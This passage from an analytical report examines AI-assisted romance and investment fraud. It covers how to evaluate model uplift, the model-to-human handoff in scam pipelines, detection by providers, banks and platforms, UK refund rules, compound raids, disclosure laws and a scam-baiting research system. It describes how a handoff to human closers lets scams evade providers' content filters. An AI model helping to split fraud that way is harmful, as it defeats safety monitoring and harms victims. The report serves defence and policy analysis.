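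Tests of a model on its own also make it easier to compare models, because every model gets the same task under the same conditions. Zhang notes that the results of expert red teaming and uplift trials depend on who takes part, how much time they have and which tasks they attempt. If one company tests its model with three highly skilled specialists and another uses ten average ones, the difference in results may have little to do with the models.

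A crime that a model can complete alone is especially worrying because someone can repeat it without finding more people to help. Standalone evaluations are the right way to test for this ability, and a high score is strong evidence of danger. But a model may score low because it fails at one step that a person could easily do, so a low score is only weak evidence of safety.

Including experts in some tests partly answers the criticism. An expert who questions a model about virology can judge whether its advice would help a specialist. But questioning a model is different from taking over a task it has half finished, and the expert usually learns nothing about how many more cases a group could handle with the model's help.

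### What a test of the whole pipeline would measure

A test of a whole pipeline would need a control group in which people do every step with the tools they had before. Without one, nobody could tell how much the model adds to what people can already do, which is its uplift. The rise from 3.8 to 46 per cent in the four-step example does not measure uplift, because it shows how much the person adds to the model.

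Suppose people working alone succeed in 90 per cent of attempts at each of the first three steps and 60 per cent at the last. The first three steps take a person nine hours per target, including targets who drop out, and the last step takes one hour. The table shows what would happen with 100 targets.

| | Successes | Hours of human work | Successes per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 44 | 973 | 4.5 |
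| Model alone | 4 | 0 | (none needed) |
| Model, then a person for the last step | 46 | 77 | 60 |

The model barely raises the success rate above what people achieve without it, but it multiplies their successes per hour of work by 13. A trial that measured only the success rate would need about 6,600 targets in each group to reliably detect the difference between 44 and 46 per cent, and it would still miss the main effect. Successes per hour of human work should therefore be one of the main outcomes, along with the amount that targets lose.

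For a test of a fraud pipeline, the control group would also have to include people who are good at getting targets to pay. Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared experts, novices, models alone and novices with models, but not experts with models. Researchers can't hire criminals, but experienced salespeople or fundraisers would be a better substitute than students with six hours of training. Another group could use the model only as an aid, as most documented scammers do, to show whether the handoff adds anything beyond that.

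Researchers could measure the effect of the handover itself by having the same closers take over conversations, some started by a model and others by a person, without telling them which was which. If the closers did equally well with both, the simple multiplication in the four-step example would be a fair estimate. If they did worse with the model's conversations, the difference would show how much trust was lost when the writer changed. Sending some cases to closers at random would also show how much a deferral rule improves results by choosing which cases to send. As in the debt-collection experiment, researchers should keep following the targets after the handover, because early results can mislead.

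Ethical limits prevent researchers from making the closing stage fully realistic. Volunteers asked to install an app risk too little, but no ethics board would let researchers take people's savings. As a compromise, researchers could give volunteers some money at the start, ask them to risk part of it, and return everything afterwards. The volunteers would need the same screening, monitoring and debriefing as in the seven-day trial. The results would still understate how hard it is to persuade people to hand over money they have earned, so the comparison between groups would be more reliable than any single success rate.

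Running such a trial for every new model would be impractical. But the human step changes much more slowly than the models, so researchers could measure the closers' success rate once, combine it with each new model's scores on the earlier steps, and repeat the full trial occasionally to check whether the rate has changed.

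## Where such an operation can be detected and stopped

When a person, rather than the model, asks for the money, a fraud is harder to detect early but easier to investigate later. The company that provides the model may see only weeks of friendly conversation. But the person still has to collect the money through accounts that banks and police can trace, and people who work for the operation can give evidence against it.

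### Who could have seen what in Katie's case

If a commercial model had written Ethan's early messages and a human closer had taken over just before Katie's first $1,000, several organisations would each have held part of the evidence.

| Party | What it could see | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The friendly messages, and other personas on the same account | The request for money and the payments |
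| Messaging platform | Which accounts contacted whom and how often, and any messages users reported | The text of encrypted chats that nobody reported |
| Telephone company | Subscriber details, ordinary calls and texts | Messages and calls inside an app such as WhatsApp |
| Bank | Katie's payments to the exchange and how they compared with her usual spending | Her reason for paying, and where the money went next |
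| Police | Katie's messages and payment records, once she complained | Any sign of the fraud before a report, and often the power to arrest people abroad |

The dating app would also have seen the match, and the cryptocurrency exchange would have known which wallet her money went to.

A model provider may see even less if scammers buy their software from a middleman. C4ADS (2026) found that one product for monitoring scam workers used more than 20 American, Chinese and French models. In such cases, each provider's customer is the software company, and the provider may handle only a small part of any one operation's work.

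Telephone companies matter more in other frauds. According to the UK Finance report summarised in nocash.ro's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* (2026), 17 per cent of British cases in which victims authorised the payment themselves began over telecom networks and 66 per cent began online. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* describes a fraud that began with cold calls from supposed bank staff. The callers passed victims to fake New York detectives and then to fake court officials. The scammers kept up the pressure over WhatsApp and Microsoft Teams, where a telephone company can't monitor them.

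Internet providers can sometimes locate the operation. AP found that scammers in at least 13 of the new compounds in Myanmar used Starlink's satellite internet service between March and May 2026. A provider can notice hundreds of devices in a remote place without reading anything they send. But this signal would weaken if a model replaced most of the workers, because the few people left to close the scams would need far fewer devices.

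### What the human step hides and exposes

The handoff weakens detection by the provider most, since the filters Gressel's team tested missed almost all the friendly dialogues. But an organisation with staff also produces paperwork. In the Poipet network, OpenAI saw scammers tell victims to pay deposits, activation fees and fictitious fines, then send screenshots as proof of payment. It also saw conversations that referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI would have seen none of this if the network had used ChatGPT only for small talk.

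Detecting romance-baiting after the closing stage has begun can still prevent most of the loss. Katie's first payment was less than 1 per cent of what she eventually lost, so a bank or police officer who had convinced her to stop at that point would have prevented the rest. This would not help a victim who sends all the money in one payment.

In an American programme called Operation Level Up, the FBI and the Secret Service look for people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud and warn them. By March 2026 they had notified 8,935 victims, 77 per cent of whom hadn't known they were being scammed. The US Department of Justice estimates that the warnings saved these victims about $563 million, or roughly $63,000 each. Nobody can know how much they would have sent, but some had been about to sell a home or take out a large loan.

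The human step therefore probably helps defenders against frauds that take large sums in several payments, if someone monitors the payments and intervenes. It helps much less against frauds like Date Bait, where each payment may be too small for a bank to question.

If a model replaced junior workers, police would lose witnesses, but a provider's records could show what the model had told each victim, which a worker handling 100 chats could hardly remember. If the operation ran a downloaded model, those records would exist only on its own computers, which police would have to seize.

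### Checking whole conversations

Following a whole conversation should help a detector, but real frauds are rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber the scams caught. In the tests of turn-by-turn detectors described earlier, GPT-4.1-mini intervened in time in half of the scams and wrongly in one of 60 legitimate conversations. Suppose it checked a million conversations, 1,000 of them scams. At those rates, it would catch 500 scams and raise about 16,650 false alarms, or 33 for every scam caught. Sixty conversations are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely, but even a rate ten times lower would produce more than three false alarms for every scam caught.

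The harm from a false alarm depends on how the platform responds. A discreet warning to the user does little harm. If staff review every alarm, strangers read thousands of innocent people's messages about illness, sex or money. If the platform bans accounts automatically, some people lose contact with friends.

The check could also run on the user's own phone, so the platform never receives the text. This would help with WhatsApp, whose encryption prevents the company from reading chats in transit. But users would still have to trust an app that inspects their private messages, and any automatic report to the company would undo much of the privacy benefit.

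A model provider can also look at a customer's account activity as a whole. One customer running thousands of human-sounding personas, as in the case of the fake dating apps, is more suspicious than a single affectionate conversation. A game or a legitimate companion service could look similar, though, so the provider would still have to check how the customer presents those personas to the public.

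### Sharing what each party knows

OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, and later passed its findings to other companies and the authorities. The lead was valuable because each company had information the other lacked. WhatsApp could connect suspicious accounts without reading their chats, and OpenAI could read what the scammers had asked its model to write. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would have found the network on its own.

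Governments have tried this on a larger scale. In May 2026, American investigators met companies including Apple, Coinbase, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX for four days and gave them information about specific targets. According to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results of U.S. & private industry ‘Disruption Week’* (2026), the companies disrupted criminal activity across more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, and the information led to $3.8 million in cryptocurrency being frozen. No bank or telephone company was among the participants named.

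These results are hard to judge. Americans reported losing over $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, so $3.8 million is less than five hours of losses. The number of accounts is more impressive, but scammers can open new ones, and the announcement includes no estimate of how much fraud the action prevented or how many accounts the companies closed by mistake.

A similar operation in October brought together 15 police agencies and 15 technology companies to target scam centres in West Africa. *West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims ‘rescued’* (Martin, 2026) reports that police in Ghana and Nigeria arrested or detained 28 people, and that Ghanaian police identified 117 suspected trafficking victims. The US Justice Department said the companies had removed 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups, but Meta gave the same figure for Facebook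 and Instagram alone. The arrests and the identification of suspected victims are clearer results than either account total.

Sharing the names of suspected scammers also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly labels somebody a scammer and ten others act on the label, that person could lose their email, social media and bank account all at once. Companies can reduce this risk by passing on the reason for suspicion as well as the name, and by checking their own records before they act.

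### Delaying payments and refunding victims

Banks have an important advantage over model providers, because a payment looks the same whether a model or a person persuaded the victim to make it. Since October 2024, the United Kingdom has required payment firms to refund eligible victims who were tricked into authorising a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and the recipient's firms each pay half, so both have a financial reason to stop fraud, and a bank that lets criminals open accounts now shares the loss.

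Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) studied the policies' first year for the UK's payments regulator. Many firms improved their monitoring and their warnings to customers. Some also held suspicious payments or had specialist staff phone the customer, which they called "breaking the spell". The monthly value of authorised push payment (APP) scams over Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million less a year.

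The rule probably caused part of that fall. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size, and so had the most to lose, reduced their rates by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least reduced theirs by at most 23 per cent. But unusually high rates tend to fall towards the average anyway, and the rule covered every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison.

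The evidence is weakest for romance-baiting because the evaluation, to keep its comparison consistent, counted only scams reported within six months, and victims may take 18 months on average to report investment scams. UK Finance (2026) recorded that losses in 2025 rose 40 per cent for investment fraud and 23 per cent for romance fraud. UK Finance counts cases when firms close them, so many of these victims may have paid before the rule took effect.

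The rule also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and between a person's own accounts, so a British victim who paid as Katie did would probably get no refund. Losses from scam payments to exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. Losses from international payments, which the rule also excludes, grew by another £39 million. Some of this growth may be fraud that criminals moved to avoid the new controls, though losses from payments to exchanges were already growing before the rule.

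The rule works well for the victims it covers. The regulator, the PSR (2026), reports that firms refunded 88 per cent of the money, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. They rejected only 3 per cent of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless. But nearly a third of all claims were outside the rule's scope.

Refunds compensate victims without taking the money back from criminals. Firms recovered only 16 per cent of the value of eligible claims, so it is much better to stop a payment than to try to recover it. But banks also delay genuine payments, such as a deposit on a flat. Frontier Economics found that such delays had increased, but found little evidence of serious wider harm. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If all the growth in international scams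 were due to the rule, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after allowing for scams not yet reported.

### Raids and the people inside

Investigators can get evidence from a compound's workers and phones that no bank or model provider has. After an armed group seized the Shunda compound in Myanmar in November 2025, FBI agents working with Thai police examined thousands of phones and hard drives and interviewed dozens of former workers. The evidence supported charges against two alleged managers. Prosecutors say that one beat or otherwise punished trafficked workers, and that the other supervised a worker who took over $3 million from a single American.

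Investigators can also get such evidence without a raid. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* describes FBI agents identifying victims from complaints, interviewing them and tracing their cryptocurrency. Payment records alone rarely show who gave the orders inside a compound, but former workers may know.

Experienced staff can also try to start again elsewhere. According to the US Department of Justice, the two Shunda managers moved to a compound in Cambodia and tried to continue the fraud there before Thai police arrested them. An operation that used a model for its front stage could probably move faster, since it would have fewer people to transport and house.

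Investigators don't always get to speak to the witnesses. *US indicts Malaysian national after Madagascar scam operation uncovered* (Greig, 2026) describes an operation that allegedly moved to Madagascar after police action in Cambodia. FBI agents gained access to more than 3,000 devices there, but Madagascar sent many suspects to China before the Americans could question them. Fifteen workers who said they had been trafficked were believed to be in jail.

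It was also hard to tell which workers were victims. Some who said they had been trafficked had employment contracts, and contracts obtained from the alleged leader offered $900 a month and a share of whatever a worker took. The FBI had not seen such contracts with forced workers before. A contract gives a defence lawyer a reason to question a worker's testimony, even though it doesn't prove that the worker was free to leave.

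Much of the harm from the raids in Cambodia fell on the workers. *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (Mahtani, 2026) describes thousands of them stranded in Phnom Penh without money or shelter. The government was fining people $10 a day for overstaying their visas, and the only shelter for trafficking victims was full. Amnesty International interviewed 73 people released from compounds and judged them all to be trafficking victims. It accused the authorities of detaining such victims as illegal migrants. The government says it treated them with care and within the law.

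Detaining compound workers or leaving them destitute hurts enforcement as well as the workers. Workers who expect detention have little reason to approach the police, and destitute workers are easy to recruit again. Shelter, legal protection and a way home would cost money, but they would help police find witnesses and make it harder for other compounds to recruit staff.

Police can also act against services that many operations share. Gulf News' *New US cybercrime unit aids crackdown on global crypto fraud rings* reports that the American strike force took down the Telegram channels of Xinbi Guarantee, a marketplace for scammers, and seized $52 million in cryptocurrency. An operation that has automated its first stage still needs to launder money, so acting against shared services remains useful even if the operation employs few workers.

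### Making machines identify themselves

Some laws require that people be told when they are dealing with a machine, which would directly expose an automated front stage. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 bans using bots to deceive people online about being artificial in order to sell them something. In 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices in phone calls count as artificial under a law that generally requires consent for calls using artificial voices, but the ruling did not require callers to disclose that they were machines.

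A disclosure law is more useful against businesses with a public presence, such as the studio that advertised its AI dating personas as human, than against fraud syndicates, which won't obey it. A regulator could act on the studio's false claim without having to prove how much each user lost.

Disclosure rules also miss the most common criminal use of AI, in which a worker copies a model's draft into a chat. The victim is still talking to a person, so Article 50's duty to identify the machine probably doesn't apply. Honest companies that comply may lose customers who dislike dealing with a bot, though this effect may have shrunk since the 2019 loan-renewal experiment.

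### Fake victims with human supervisors

Defenders can also divide work between models and people. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a system built at the University of California San Diego to study long-running scams. It gave 37 invented people social media profiles and waited for scammers to contact them. A language model then played the victim, moved to WhatsApp if the scammer asked, and tried to learn how the scammer wanted to be paid.

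People handled the decisions that carried the most risk. They chose which contacts to answer, approved the first ten interactions with each contact, and confirmed every move to WhatsApp and every synthetic selfie. After those ten interactions, the model could reply by itself, but a person had to check the conversation at least once for every ten messages from the scammer.

The staff therefore had both roles that "human in the loop" can describe. They helped complete the deception when they approved a selfie, but by ending conversations that didn't clearly look like scams, they protected anyone who might have contacted a persona innocently. The system never wrote again to people who had stopped replying. A university ethics board approved the study, including the deception.

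Over seven weeks in summer 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the personas, and the system engaged with 568 of them. Conversations with at least ten turns lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest lasted 46 days. Scammers asked to change platforms in 63 per cent of conversations, and about a third of conversations moved to WhatsApp.

The model cost only about $2 a day at peak use, so human time was probably the main expense. The scammers sent 21,096 messages. Checking one in ten would mean about 2,100 checks, or 43 a day, plus the closer supervision at the start. Anyone running a larger version would have to decide which conversations most needed a person, as a fraud operation with too few closers does.

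It is less clear how much the system can do to stop fraud. Scammers who mentioned cryptocurrency addresses or payment services typically did so only after about 75 messages, while the average conversation had 44. Spokoyny and colleagues found a link, payment account or similar lead in 17 per cent of all conversations and in 37 per cent of those that moved to WhatsApp. Banks and police could use these leads to find other victims or freeze accounts, but the study tested whether the system worked, not whether it reduced losses.

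The person on the other side may also be a captive whose bosses punish missed quotas. A fake victim who occupies such a worker for weeks wastes the syndicate's labour but may get the worker punished. Defenders could lower this risk by ending each conversation once they have the payment details.
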